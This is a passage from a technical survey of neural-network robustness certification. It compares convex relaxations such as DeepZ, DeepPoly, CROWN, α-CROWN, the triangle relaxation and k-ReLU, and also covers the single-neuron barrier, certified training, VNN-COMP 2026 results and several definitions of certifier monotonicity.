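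$$\lambda y \;\le\; z \;\le\; \lambda y - \lambda l, \qquad \lambda = \frac{u}{u-l}.$$

DeepZ's upper line is the same as DeepPoly's. To describe the strip between the lines, DeepZ adds a new noise symbol for each unstable neuron. If every layer has $n$ neurons, a neuron in layer $t$ can have about $tn$ coefficients, and computing them takes up to about $tn^2$ multiplications. Back-substitution in DeepPoly takes the same order of work. DeepZ needs less computation when most neurons are stable, because stable neurons add no symbols.

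Fast-Lin uses the same two lines but carries them to the input by back-substitution. *Certified Defenses* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2021) treats Fast-Lin as equivalent to DeepZ because both produce the same bounds.

### Smaller area does not guarantee a better bound

For $l = -1$ and $u = 3$, the areas are 12 for the interval rectangle, 3 for the DeepZ strip and 2 for the DeepPoly enclosure. In general, the strip has area $u|l|$, and the DeepPoly enclosure is never larger than the strip.

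But neither shape contains the other. At $y = -1$ in this example, DeepPoly's lower line allows $z = -1$, while the strip's lower bound is $-0.75$. At $y = 3$, DeepPoly allows only the correct value, 3, while the strip's lower bound is 2.25. The weights in later layers determine which error matters more, so either method can give the better final bound, as the 2019 experiments showed.

Even interval arithmetic can give tighter bounds than DeepPoly and CROWN. Jovanović and colleagues use a network that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x + w) + 1$ for $x$ in $[-1, 1]$, where $w$ is an adjustable parameter. The output is never below 1, and interval arithmetic proves this for every $w$ between $-1$ and 1. CROWN also proves it when $w \le 0$. But when $w$ is positive, CROWN bounds the ReLU from below with a line of slope 1, and its lower bound on the output becomes $w$. At $w = 0.1$, interval arithmetic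 gives a lower bound of 1, while CROWN gives 0.1.

Simple changes can rule out such losses. In *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, Baader, Müller and colleagues (2024) state that DeepPoly is strictly more precise than intervals if it always uses slope 0. In *On the tightness of linear relaxation based robustness certification methods*, Tang (2022) computes both interval and linear bounds for every neuron and keeps the better one, which adds little computation.

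### Tuning the slopes

α-CROWN lets the lower slope of each unstable neuron take any value from 0 to 1. Every choice is sound, so the certified lower bound is a function of the slopes that the certifier can raise by gradient ascent. It can stop after any number of steps and still have a valid bound. Each step costs about as much as a CROWN run plus the calculation of its gradient. According to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, the verifier α,β-CROWN tunes the bounds of intermediate layers together with those of the final layer.

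The running example with biases of 0.01 shows how much this can help. DeepPoly chose slope 1 at all three ReLUs that affect the margin and got a certified lower bound of $-0.98$. Suppose we keep the first two slopes and change only the slope $\alpha$ of the ReLU after $x_7$. Since $x_7 \ge 2x_1 + 0.02 \ge -1.98$, the bound becomes

$$x_{11} - x_{12} \;\ge\; 1 - 1.98\,\alpha .$$

Gradient ascent lowers $\alpha$. The proof succeeds once $\alpha$ is below about 0.505, and at $\alpha = 0$ the bound is 1.

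With the best slopes, α-CROWN is never looser than DeepPoly, Fast-Lin or interval arithmetic, because the slopes those methods use are among its options. Gradient ascent may not find the best slopes, but a run that starts from DeepPoly's slopes and keeps the tightest bound it finds can't be looser than DeepPoly.

### The triangle relaxation

DeepPoly has to choose between the lower bounds $z \ge 0$ and $z \ge y$. The triangle relaxation keeps both:

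$$z \ge 0, \qquad z \ge y, \qquad z \le \frac{u\,(y-l)}{u-l}.$$

These three inequalities describe the convex hull of the ReLU's graph on $[l, u]$, the smallest convex set that contains it. The hull's area is $u|l|/2$ (1.5 in the example above), half that of the DeepZ strip.

A linear-programming solver avoids the exponential growth that two lower bounds per neuron would cause in back-substitution. It treats all the neurons as variables, imposes all the inequalities at once and minimizes the margin numerically. A certifier must solve two such programs for every neuron that feeds a ReLU to get the tightest pre-activation bounds as well. This takes polynomial time but is far slower than back-substitution.

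α-CROWN and the triangle relaxation are closely related. If both use the same pre-activation bounds, computed in the usual layer-by-layer way, the best slopes give the same answer as the linear program, by linear-programming duality. α-CROWN therefore approximates the solver's answer using operations that run well on graphics processors.

### The single-neuron barrier

Salman and colleagues showed that the triangle relaxation limits the precision of every method that relaxes each ReLU separately, including intervals, DeepZ and DeepPoly. This limit is called the single-neuron barrier or the convex relaxation barrier.

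A network with one ReLU is enough to show it. The maximum of two numbers is

$$\max(a, b) = b + \mathrm{ReLU}(a - b).$$

If $a$ and $b$ each range over $[0, 1]$, their maximum can't exceed 1. The ReLU's input ranges over $[-1, 1]$, so the triangle's upper line is $\tfrac12(a - b) + \tfrac12$, and the best upper bound on the output is $\tfrac12(a + b) + \tfrac12$, which equals 1.5 at $a = b = 1$. No single-neuron relaxation of this network can prove, for example, that the output stays below 1.2, although it does.

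The barrier affects trained networks too. According to Baader and colleagues, Salman and colleagues tested a wide range of networks and found a substantial gap between the share of inputs that the triangle relaxation could certify and the upper bound on the share that were truly robust. Tang reports that, in the same experiments, solving the relaxed problem exactly did little to close the gap left by a faster approximation.

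A more recent measurement comes from SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool by Konstantin Kaulen that was entered in the 2026 verification competition. It looks for a counterexample, then tries CROWN and α-CROWN, and stops without an answer if none of these succeeds. It never splits a problem into cases. The table covers six benchmarks on which the strongest tools settled every instance, so the number of true properties is known.

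| Benchmark | Network parameters | True properties | Proved by SuperSimple |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalBeWare (malware classification) | 102,000 to 1.5 million | 121 | 120 (99%) |
| Dist Shift (sheared digits) | 342,000 to 855,000 | 64 | 53 (83%) |
| ACAS Xu (aircraft collision avoidance) | 13,000 | 139 | 54 (39%) |
| safeNLP (sentence classification) | 4,000 | 418 | 161 (39%) |
| ReluSplitter (rewritten networks) | 13,000 to 625,000 | 96 | 28 (29%) |
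| LinearizeNN (aircraft taxiing) | 203,000 | 59 | 14 (24%) |

Most of these failures could in principle come from poorly tuned slopes or time limits instead of the barrier. The safeNLP result is the easiest to interpret because its networks have a single hidden layer of 128 ReLUs. The pre-activation bounds are therefore exact, and the best slopes would match the triangle relaxation. Unless gradient ascent stopped well short of the optimum, no single-neuron method could find most of the 257 missing proofs.

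Network size does not reliably predict the gap. SuperSimple did much worse on the tiny safeNLP networks than on malware classifiers with up to 1.5 million parameters. One reason is that difficulty also depends on how many neurons are unstable. The ReluSplitter benchmark includes networks rewritten to compute the same function with more unstable neurons, which makes the same property harder to prove.

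### Relaxing several neurons together

To get past the barrier, a certifier has to use relations between the inputs of different ReLUs. *Beyond the Single Neuron Convex Barrier for Neural Network Certification* (Singh, Ganvir and colleagues) introduced k-ReLU, which relaxes $k$ ReLUs of one layer together.

The first layer of the running example shows the gain. There, $x_3 = x_1 + x_2$ and $x_4 = x_1 - x_2$ both range over $[-2, 2]$, but they can't both be at an end of that range. For all inputs in the square, $|x_3| + |x_4| \le 2$. Because $|y| = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(y) - y$, this fact is a linear inequality in the inputs and outputs of the two ReLUs:

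$$2x_5 + 2x_6 - x_3 - x_4 \le 2 .$$

k-ReLU adds this constraint for $k = 2$. Since $x_3 + x_4 = 2x_1$, the constraint implies that $x_7 = x_5 + x_6 \le 1 + x_1 \le 2$, which is the true maximum. DeepPoly and the triangle relaxation both give an upper bound of 3. In the k-ReLU paper, Singh and colleagues use the same first layer to bound $x_5 + 2x_6$. DeepPoly gives an upper bound of 5 with or without the triangle constraints, and the joint constraint lowers it to 4, the true maximum.

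For each group, k-ReLU first uses DeepPoly to bound every sum of the group's inputs with coefficients $-1$, 0 or 1, which gives $3^k - 1$ inequalities. Each of the $2^k$ combinations of active and inactive ReLUs then gives one piece, and k-ReLU computes the convex hull of all the pieces. This can take exponential time in $k$, so Singh and colleagues compute the hull directly only for groups of two or three, and build relaxations of larger groups from overlapping small ones. They group the ReLUs with the largest triangles together, because relaxing them jointly can gain the most precision. Relaxing a whole layer of $n$ ReLUs jointly would be most precise, but would require combining $2^n$ pieces.

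Singh and colleagues measured the effect on an MNIST network with nine layers of 200 neurons, using a box of half-width 0.015. They computed an interval for each output and multiplied the widths to get the volume of the output box:

| ReLUs relaxed together | Volume of output box |
|---|---|
| 1 | $4.5 \times 10^{14}$ |
| 2 | $5.1 \times 10^{7}$ |
| 3 | $3.0 \times 10^{5}$ |

The volume falls by a factor of about 1.5 billion between the first and last rows, but it is the product of ten output interval widths. The typical width falls by a factor of about 5 with pairs of neurons and about 8 with triples. That is still a large improvement, and most of it comes from moving from single neurons to pairs.

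PRIMA, a later multi-neuron method, replaces exact convex hulls with faster approximations. Such multi-neuron relaxations are at least as tight as the triangle relaxation, as long as they keep its constraints.

### Semidefinite relaxations and exact search

Semidefinite relaxations start from an exact description of the ReLU by quadratic constraints:

$$z \ge 0, \qquad z \ge y, \qquad z\,(z - y) = 0 .$$

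The last equation forces $z$ to be either 0 or $y$. The relaxation replaces each product of two neurons with a new variable and requires the matrix of these products to be positive semidefinite, meaning it has no negative eigenvalues. Products of different neurons let the relaxation represent relations that the triangles cannot represent. But the matrix has a row and a column for every neuron, so its size grows with the square of the number of neurons. Jovanović and colleagues report that the approach is limited to small networks, and that linear relaxations outperform it even on those.

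Tang cites a proof that the semidefinite relaxation is tight for a single-layer network, and says the proof's author expects it not to be tight for deeper ones. The result can't cover every certification problem with one hidden layer, because those problems are NP-hard, whereas solvers can handle semidefinite programs efficiently to any fixed accuracy.

Exact methods replace convex enclosures with either a mixed-integer solver, using a binary variable for each of the $N$ unstable ReLUs, or branch and bound.

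The next table summarises the methods for a network with $n$ neurons in every layer. The areas are for $l = -1$ and $u = 3$.

| Method | Enclosure of an unstable ReLU | Area | Work to bound a neuron in layer $t$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | Rectangle | 12 | About $2n$ operations |
| DeepZ, Fast-Lin | Parallel lines of slope $u/(u-l)$ | 3 | Up to about $tn^2$ |
| DeepPoly, CROWN | Upper line, lower slope 0 or 1 | 2 | Up to about $tn^2$ |
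| α-CROWN | Upper line, tuned lower slope | 2 to 6 | Up to about $tn^2$ per gradient step |
| Triangle | Convex hull of the graph | 1.5 | Two linear programs with up to about $tn$ neurons |
| k-ReLU, PRIMA | Joint polytope for a group of ReLUs | – | Linear programs, plus a convex hull for each group |
| Semidefinite | Quadratic constraints linking neurons | – | A program with about $(tn)^2$ unknowns |
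| Exact search | The ReLU itself | 0 | Up to $2^N$ cases |

α-CROWN can end up with a larger area than DeepPoly because it optimises the final bound instead of the area.

### Functions that a relaxation can analyse exactly

A certifier can compute different bounds for two networks that represent the same function, so choosing a different network for the function might avoid imprecision. Baader and colleagues studied when a continuous piecewise linear function, the kind that ReLU networks compute, can be represented by a network that allows a precise analysis. They call an analysis precise if it returns the exact minimum and maximum of the output on every input box.

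For functions of one variable, interval arithmetic can handle every monotone function. Baader and colleagues build these functions from steps that rise from 0 to a height $\beta$ between $x_0$ and $x_1$:

$$\beta - \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\beta - \frac{\beta}{x_1 - x_0}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - x_0)\right).$$

The inner ReLU clips values below 0 and the outer ReLU clips values above $\beta$, so the interval is exact. Adding several rising steps keeps it exact, because they all reach their largest values at the same end of the input interval.

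Interval arithmetic can't give exact bounds for some convex functions, such as $|x|$, whichever network we use to represent them. With $|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ on $[-1, 1]$, it gives $[0, 2]$ instead of $[0, 1]$. DeepPoly with slope 0 gives the exact range, because the two upper lines, $0.5x + 0.5$ and $-0.5x + 0.5$, add up to 1. Baader and colleagues proved that every monotone or convex function of one variable has a network that DeepPoly with a fixed slope can analyse precisely. This holds whether the slope is 0 or 1, because replacing each $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ with $x + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ turns one case into the other.

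These theorems do not cover DeepPoly's usual rule, which picks the slope by area. On $[-1, 1.1]$, that rule gives slope 1 to $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and slope 0 to $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, so the lower bound on $|x|$ is $-1$.

The triangle relaxation can handle the same two classes of function, but it is precise for many more of the networks that represent them. Baader and colleagues write a convex function as a linear term plus one ReLU for each kink. Each ReLU can open to the left or to the right, so a function with $m$ kinks has $2^m$ such representations, and the triangle relaxation is precise for all of them. DeepPoly with slope 0 is precise for only one network of a similar form, in which every ReLU opens away from the function's minimum. Baader and colleagues leave open whether DeepPoly or the triangle relaxation can handle every piecewise linear function of one variable. Multi-neuron relaxations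 can, using networks with a single hidden layer.

With two or more variables, every single-neuron relaxation is imprecise for some very simple functions. Baader and colleagues proved that no finite ReLU network for $\max(a, b)$ has a precise triangle analysis. A different network might remove the error of 0.5 in the example above on the unit square, but it would be imprecise on some other box. Yet the exact range is easy to compute. The maximum is monotone in both variables, so its values at two corners of any box give its range there.

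The theorem rules out exact analysis but still allows close approximation. Baader and colleagues cite an earlier result that, for any continuous function and any $\varepsilon > 0$, there is a ReLU network for which even interval bounds are accurate to within $\varepsilon$. But the networks in these constructions become infinitely wide as $\varepsilon$ approaches 0.

### Why looser relaxations often train better networks

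Certified training is meant to produce networks that are easy to certify. At each step, it runs a certifier on boxes around the training examples and adjusts the weights to improve the worst-case bounds. Surprisingly, several groups found that tighter bounds were worse for this.

Jovanović and colleagues demonstrated the paradox on MNIST. To measure each method's tightness, they took a normally trained convolutional network, plotted the share of images the method certified as a function of $\varepsilon$, and computed the area under the curve. They then trained the same architecture with each method and recorded the share of images certified at $\varepsilon = 0.3$.

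| Relaxation | Tightness | Certified after training |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

hBox uses the interval rectangle at unstable ReLUs but back-substitutes exactly through the rest of the network. CROWN-IBP here means a relaxation that computes pre-activation bounds with intervals and uses CROWN only for the final bounds. The loosest method did best by a wide margin, although CROWN narrowly beat the slightly looser DeepZ.

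Jovanović and colleagues proved that hBox certifies every input that intervals certify on the same network. The best possible network for hBox is therefore at least as good as the best one for intervals. For hBox, at least, the problem must be that training fails to find good networks, not that they don't exist.

One proposed cause is that the bounds are discontinuous in the network's parameters. In the network that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x + w) + 1$, CROWN's lower bound drops from 1 to 0 as $w$ passes 0, because the slope it uses to bound the ReLU from below switches. Training follows gradients, and the gradient just before a jump gives no information about the bound after it. hBox's bounds jump where a neuron becomes stable. For the difference of two identical ReLUs, which is always 0, its lower bound falls towards $-2$ as $w$ approaches 1 and then jumps to 0. A large network can have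 such a jump at any ReLU.

Jovanović and colleagues proved that interval and DeepZ bounds are continuous in the weights. In DeepZ, the slope $u/(u-l)$ tends to 1 as $l$ approaches 0 and to 0 as $u$ approaches 0, so the parallel lines converge to the exact bounds for a stable neuron.

Jovanović and colleagues attribute DeepZ's poor result to a different cause, sensitivity. They shift the first layer's weights by a small amount $\delta$ and write the output bounds as ratios of polynomials in $\delta$. Sensitivity is the highest degree these polynomials can have. DeepZ divides by $u - l$ at each unstable neuron, and later layers use the results in further divisions, so the degree grows from layer to layer. When the degree is high, the loss can change in complicated ways after a tiny step.

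The two causes together fit all five results, but the table is weak evidence for how much each matters, because three of the four tighter relaxations are discontinuous and also differ from intervals in other ways.

*Gaussian Loss Smoothing*, the 2024 paper that identified DeepPoly's sensitivity to small changes, tested the explanation more directly by averaging the loss over random changes to the weights, which smooths out the jumps. Training with tight relaxations then often outperformed established methods on the same architecture. This supports the view that the difficulty lies mainly in optimisation. The expressivity theorems also support this view for functions of one variable, where tighter relaxations can analyse more networks exactly. For functions of several variables, however, Baader and colleagues conclude that even the best single-neuron relaxation severely limits what a precisely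 analysable network can represent.

Interval bounds are still central in practice. Baader and colleagues wrote in 2024 that all state-of-the-art certified training methods used them. A benchmark in the 2026 competition uses networks trained with MTL-IBP, which combines an interval-based loss with ordinary adversarial training. On CIFAR-10 with $\varepsilon = 2/255$, its standard-width network classified 83.5% of test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN certified 66.0%. With $\varepsilon = 8/255$, these figures fell to 57.2% and 35.5%. Although these networks are trained with interval bounds, certifying them takes a much stronger method. Across six networks and 60,000 properties, α,β-CROWN timed out on 2,994, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per property.

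### What the best verifiers can do now

The annual International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) runs tools on cloud machines of equal cost. Each benchmark is worth up to 100 points, and tools earn points for both proofs and valid counterexamples. A team led by Huan Zhang has entered CROWN-based verifiers for years. Wyllie (2024) reported the team's fourth win in a row in *Zhang team reaches new heights in neural network verification*, and α,β-CROWN won in both 2025 and 2026.

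This table gives each tool's share of the available points in the main track, using the stricter of the two scorings that Kaulen and colleagues published for 2025. The last column gives the share of the 3,373 instances in 2026 that the tool solved.

| Tool | Main approach | Points, 2025 | Points, 2026 | Solved, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | Tuned linear bounds | 98% | 98% | 94% |
| Vibecheck | Mixture of relaxations | – | 95% | 92% |
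| PyRAT | Zonotopes | 77% | 76% | 79% |
| NeuralSAT | Logical search with relaxations | 89% | 72% | 78% |
| NNV | Star sets (a type of polytope) | 50% | 48% | 59% |
| CORA | Zonotopes | 62% | 44% | 53% |

The main track grew from 16 to 24 benchmarks between the two years, so a change in a tool's share doesn't necessarily mean the tool got better or worse. Vibecheck, which was new in 2026, combines tuned linear bounds, zonotopes, star sets and mixed-integer programming. Its developers built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

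safeNLP inflates the overall solved shares, because it has 1,080 small instances and the top two tools solved them all. α,β-CROWN solved 91% of the remaining instances. It solved 80% on CIFAR-100 networks with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters and 62% on small vision transformers. Both of these benchmarks exclude cases that CROWN could easily prove, so the two shares understate what the tool can do on randomly chosen images. It solved 63% on the MTL-IBP networks, whose benchmark was designed to include many slow cases.

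The largest network in the main track was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties, which cover input changes ranging from altering a single pixel to altering every pixel slightly. A control benchmark used a network with only 275 parameters. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 80 of its instances, and no other tool solved more than nine.

Ladner and colleagues conclude that the best tools run linear bound propagation on GPUs inside a branch-and-bound search. These tools use fairly loose bounds on each subproblem so that they can examine many subproblems quickly. SuperSimple, which uses CROWN and α-CROWN but does no splitting, proved 544 properties in the main track, compared with 1,982 for α,β-CROWN.

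## Three meanings of monotonicity for a certifier

Branch and bound often cuts an input region into smaller boxes and runs a certifier on each one. Researchers use the word "monotone" for several versions of the natural expectation that bounds never get worse as the region shrinks, and a certifier can satisfy one version while violating another.

### Monotone functions and monotone certifiers

A function of one variable is monotone if it never decreases, or never increases, as its input grows. ReLU, sigmoid and tanh are monotone, which makes them easy to bound. As *A Toolbox for Fast Interval Arithmetic in numpy* (2023) notes, the values of a monotone function at the two ends of an interval give its exact range.

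Monotonicity of a certifier is a relation between its result on a region $Y$ and its result on a smaller region $X$ inside $Y$, whereas monotonicity of a function is a relation between its values at points. Neither implies the other. The function $|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ is not monotone, but its interval bounds never loosen when the input interval shrinks. A zonotope certifier violates the strictest of the three definitions below on $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, which is monotone.

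### The definitions

Take one network and one margin that should be positive. For a region $X$, let $L^X$ be the certification objective and let

$$b(X) = \min_{x \in X} L^X(x)$$

be the certified lower bound. The table gives the condition that each kind of monotonicity imposes whenever $X \subseteq Y$.

| The certifier is | if |
|---|---|
| verdict-monotone | $b(Y) > 0$ implies $b(X) > 0$ |
| bound-monotone | $b(X) \ge b(Y)$ |
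| objective-monotonic | $\min_{x \in X} L^X(x) \ge \min_{x \in X} L^Y(x)$ |

Verdict-monotonicity means that if a certifier proves a property on a region, it also proves it on every subregion. Bound-monotonicity means that the bounds it computes on a subregion are never looser than those it computes on the whole region.

Objective-monotonicity comes from *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (Dimitrov, Singh and colleagues), which uses it to analyse an algorithm that shrinks a region until a certifier succeeds. Both sides of the inequality are minima over the smaller region $X$, but the left side uses the objective computed for $X$ and the right side uses the one computed for $Y$. The objective for $Y$ is still valid on $X$ because it lies below the margin at every point of $Y$, including those in $X$. The condition therefore means that rerunning the certifier on $X$ never gives a worse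 bound than keeping the objective for $Y$.

*Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops* (2023) uses the same fact. It takes the linear bounds CROWN computes on one interval and evaluates them on smaller intervals inside it. If the linear bounds are fixed, the resulting numerical bounds cannot get worse as the region shrinks, because the minimum of a fixed function over fewer points cannot be lower. They can get worse only when the certifier recomputes the linear bounds for the smaller region.

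Objective-monotonicity implies bound-monotonicity:

$$b(X) = \min_{x \in X} L^X(x) \;\ge\; \min_{x \in X} L^Y(x) \;\ge\; \min_{x \in Y} L^Y(x) = b(Y).$$

The first inequality is the definition, and the second holds because $X$ lies inside $Y$. Bound-monotonicity in turn implies verdict-monotonicity, because if $b(Y)$ is positive and $b(X)$ is at least as large, then $b(X)$ is positive too.

### Where the converses fail

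On a single network, a certifier can be verdict-monotone without being bound-monotone. For example, its lower bound might fall from 3 to 2 when the region shrinks, which is still enough to prove the property.

The difference disappears if the condition must hold on every network. Adding a constant to the output bias of the right class shifts the margin by that constant, and it shifts the bounds of DeepPoly, CROWN and the zonotope certifiers by the same amount, because no ReLU follows the output layer. Suppose $b(X) < b(Y)$ on some network, where $X$ is a subregion of $Y$. Choose $c$ with $b(X) \le c < b(Y)$ and subtract it from that bias. The bound is then positive on $Y$ but not on $X$, so any loss of precision on a subregion leads to a lost proof on a network that differs only in one bias.

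Objective-monotonicity is a stronger requirement. For the one-neuron network $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, the zonotope certifier DeepZ uses the lower line $\lambda x$ on $[l, u]$, where $\lambda = u/(u-l)$. On $Y = [-3, 1]$ the line is $x/4$, with minimum $-0.75$. On $X = [-1, 1]$ the line is $x/2$, with minimum $-0.5$. The certified lower bound improves, but keeping the old line $x/4$ on $X$ would have given a better bound of $-0.25$.

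On this network DeepZ is bound-monotone for all intervals, not just these two. When the neuron is unstable, its lower bound is

$$\lambda l = -\frac{1}{1/u + 1/|l|},$$

which rises towards 0 as $u$ or $|l|$ shrinks. Once the neuron is stable, the bound is exact.

Violations of objective-monotonicity are easy to find here. As long as the neuron stays unstable, the new line does worse than the old one whenever its slope is larger. The slope is larger whenever the ratio $u/|l|$ grows, which means that the shrinking removes a larger share of the negative side of the interval than of the positive side.

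Dimitrov and colleagues state that most practical certifiers, including DeepPoly, are not objective-monotonic, but that in practice the inequality holds for most combinations of a network and two regions. They expect this because a violation requires a larger over-approximation on the smaller region, and a certifier would not be tight if this happened often. The DeepZ example weakens this argument. Over $[-1, 1]$, the new pair of lines encloses an area of 1, compared with 1.5 for the old pair, and is worse only near $x = -1$, where the lower bound takes its minimum. Tightness alone therefore doesn't make violations rare, and experiments are needed to measure how often they occur.

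### One rival class at a time

When there are several rival classes, a certifier computes one linear function for each, and Dimitrov and colleagues define the certification objective as the function with the lowest minimum on the region. The class that supplies this function can change when the region shrinks, so objective-monotonicity has to be defined with some care.

Suppose a network with one input $x$ has outputs $0$, $-x$ and $x$, and the first class is correct. The margins of the first class over the other two are $x$ and $-x$. Because the network is affine, DeepPoly and every other certifier that treats affine layers exactly will derive these margin functions without error.

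| Region | Minimum of $x$ | Minimum of $-x$ | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| $Y = [-3, 2]$ | $-3$ | $-2$ | $x$ |
| $X = [-1, 2]$ | $-1$ | $-2$ | $-x$ |

On $X$, the new objective $-x$ has a minimum of $-2$, and the old objective $x$ has a minimum of $-1$. The inequality fails, although the certifier is exact and its overall bound has risen from $-3$ to $-2$. Read literally, the definition excludes every certifier that is exact on affine networks, so we could not learn anything about how DeepPoly handles ReLUs from the fact that it violates the definition.

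Applying the definition to each rival class separately solves this problem. In the example, neither function changes between $Y$ and $X$, so the two sides of the inequality are equal for each rival. The definition still covers the overall verdict, because if no rival's bound falls, the lowest bound doesn't fall either.

### Interval arithmetic and Moore's inclusion isotonicity

Interval arithmetic is bound-monotone on every ReLU network. The proof goes layer by layer. Suppose that each neuron's interval $[l'_j, u'_j]$ for the region $X$ lies inside its interval $[l_j, u_j]$ for $Y$. This is true of the inputs, because $X$ lies inside $Y$. For $Y$, the lower bound of a weighted sum in the next layer is

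$$v + \sum_{w_j > 0} w_j\, l_j + \sum_{w_j < 0} w_j\, u_j .$$

Going from $Y$ to $X$ can only raise each $l_j$ and lower each $u_j$, so neither sum in the lower bound can fall. By the same reasoning, the upper bound can't rise. ReLU is nondecreasing, so applying it to the endpoints of both intervals keeps the interval for $X$ inside the one for $Y$. The intervals therefore stay nested through every layer up to the margin, and the margin's lower bound on $X$ is at least its lower bound on $Y$.

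Interval arithmetic is also objective-monotonic if we treat its bound as a constant function of the input. The old objective then has the same minimum on $X$ as on $Y$, and the two definitions coincide.

Ramon Moore, a founder of interval analysis, studied this property long before anyone certified neural networks. Let $F$ map each input box to a box that should contain the function's values. $F$ is inclusion isotonic if

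$$X \subseteq Y \quad \text{implies} \quad F(X) \subseteq F(Y).$$

For a margin, this means that when the region shrinks, the lower bound never falls and the upper bound never rises. In other words, bound-monotonicity holds for both the margin and its negative. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018) proves that interval arithmetic on ReLU networks has this property, using the term "inclusion isotonic". *Specification-Guided Safety Verification for Feedforward Neural Networks* (2018) proves it for a wider class of activation functions, using the term "inclusion monotonic".

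These proofs work because composition preserves isotonicity. If $F$ and $G$ are inclusion isotonic and $X \subseteq Y$, then $F(X) \subseteq F(Y)$, so $G(F(X)) \subseteq G(F(Y))$. *(Extended) Interval Analysis* (Brucker and Stell, 2025) formalises isotonicity and its composition rule in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant that checks every step by computer.

An inclusion isotonic method can still be imprecise. For $x$ in $[-1, 1]$, interval arithmetic evaluates $(x+1)^2$ as $[0, 4]$, which is exact. If we first expand the square to $x^2 + 2x + 1$, it gives $[-1, 4]$, even though both calculations are inclusion isotonic.

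Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard (2023), in *Adaptive Certified Training*, use a version of bound-monotonicity for balls around a single input. They assume that the certified bound gets strictly worse as the radius grows, so that at most one radius makes it exactly zero. They observed this behaviour for interval bounds on networks with ordinary initial weights. The proof above guarantees that interval bounds never improve as the radius grows, whatever the network, but they can stay constant. For example, for the margin $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + 1$ around $x = 0$, the interval bound is 1 at every radius.

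Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2025) show in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* that CROWN is not inclusion isotonic. They also prove that its bounds always lie inside those of a cruder method that is inclusion isotonic. The cruder method uses interval arithmetic for affine layers. At a ReLU with input interval $[l, u]$, it returns $[0, 0]$ if $u \le 0$ and otherwise leaves the interval unchanged. So when the region shrinks, CROWN's lower bound may fall, but not below the cruder method's lower bound on the original region.

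### The triangle relaxation

The triangle-relaxation linear program is bound-monotone if its pre-activation bounds are nested, meaning each neuron's interval $[l', u']$ for $X$ lies inside its interval $[l, u]$ for $Y$.

The triangle's inequalities are wrong for stable neurons, whose $l$ and $u$ have the same sign. If both are negative, for example, only inputs with $y = l$ satisfy the inequalities, so the program ignores the rest of the region. *Tightened Convex Relaxations for Neural Network Robustness Certification* (Anderson, Ma and colleagues, 2020) points out this problem and therefore requires $l \le 0 \le u$. We can ensure this by replacing a positive $l$ or a negative $u$ with 0. The triangle then collapses to the correct line, $z = y$ or $z = 0$, and the intervals remain nested.

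Now compare the upper lines for the two regions at the ends of the smaller interval. At $y = l'$ the new line is at height 0, and at $y = u'$ it is at height $u'$. The old line is higher by

$$\frac{u\,(l' - l)}{u - l} \quad \text{at } y = l' \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{|l|\,(u - u')}{u - l} \quad \text{at } y = u' .$$

Neither difference is negative, and both lines are straight, so the old line is never below the new one between $l'$ and $u'$. The other two constraints, $z \ge 0$ and $z \ge y$, are the same for both regions. The new triangle therefore lies inside the old one, and the program for $Y$ allows every combination of neuron values that the program for $X$ allows. Since the program for $X$ minimises the same margin over a smaller set, its minimum can't be lower than the minimum for $Y$.

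Anderson and colleagues proved this for networks with one layer and remarked that it generalises to deeper ones. They assume exact pre-activation bounds, which are always nested. In a deep network, however, finding exact bounds is as hard as certification itself, so whether the general result holds depends on how the bounds are computed. Interval arithmetic gives nested bounds. Solving the triangle program for every neuron, layer by layer, does too, because if the bounds are nested up to one layer, the argument above shows that they are nested at the next. DeepPoly's bounds are not guaranteed to be nested, so a triangle program that uses them as its pre-activation bounds may not be monotone.

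With nested bounds, the triangle program is also objective-monotonic. Suppose it proves a linear objective $L^Y$ on $Y$. Then the margin is at least $L^Y(x)$ for every combination of values that the program for $Y$ allows, including all those that the program for $X$ allows. The optimum on $X$ is therefore at least the minimum of $L^Y$ over $X$.

α-CROWN with the best slopes matches the triangle program, so it is also bound-monotone when its pre-activation bounds are nested. This is not guaranteed if gradient ascent stops before reaching the best slopes.

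### Soundness without monotonicity

In Moore's theory, monotonicity is a way to prove soundness. Boetius and colleagues restate what they call the fundamental theorem of interval analysis: if $F$ is inclusion isotonic and gives the exact value of $f$ on every single point, then $F(X)$ contains $f(x)$ for every $x$ in $X$. This holds because the point $x$ is itself a box inside $X$, so $F(X)$ must contain the result for that box, which is $f(x)$. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* uses this argument to show that interval bounds on a network are correct.

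The same argument works for any bound-monotone certifier. If its bound never exceeds the true margin on single-point regions, it is sound on all regions. Without this condition, monotonicity does not guarantee soundness. For example, a certifier that returns the bound 7 for every region and every network is monotone but unsound.

Soundness does not require monotonicity, because it concerns one region at a time. DeepPoly's soundness proof, for example, does not involve comparing regions. Boetius and colleagues rely on this property of soundness in an algorithm that bounds the probability that a network's output is acceptable. The algorithm splits the input space into boxes and runs a method such as CROWN on each. It then adds up the probabilities of the boxes where the method proves the output acceptable, which gives a lower bound on the overall probability. Their soundness theorem assumes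 only that the bounds on each box are valid, so it covers CROWN even though CROWN is not isotonic.

Monotonicity also has a long history in abstract interpretation, the theory behind DeepPoly. There, a transformer $f^{\#}$ is monotone if a description of fewer values always leads to a description of fewer values:

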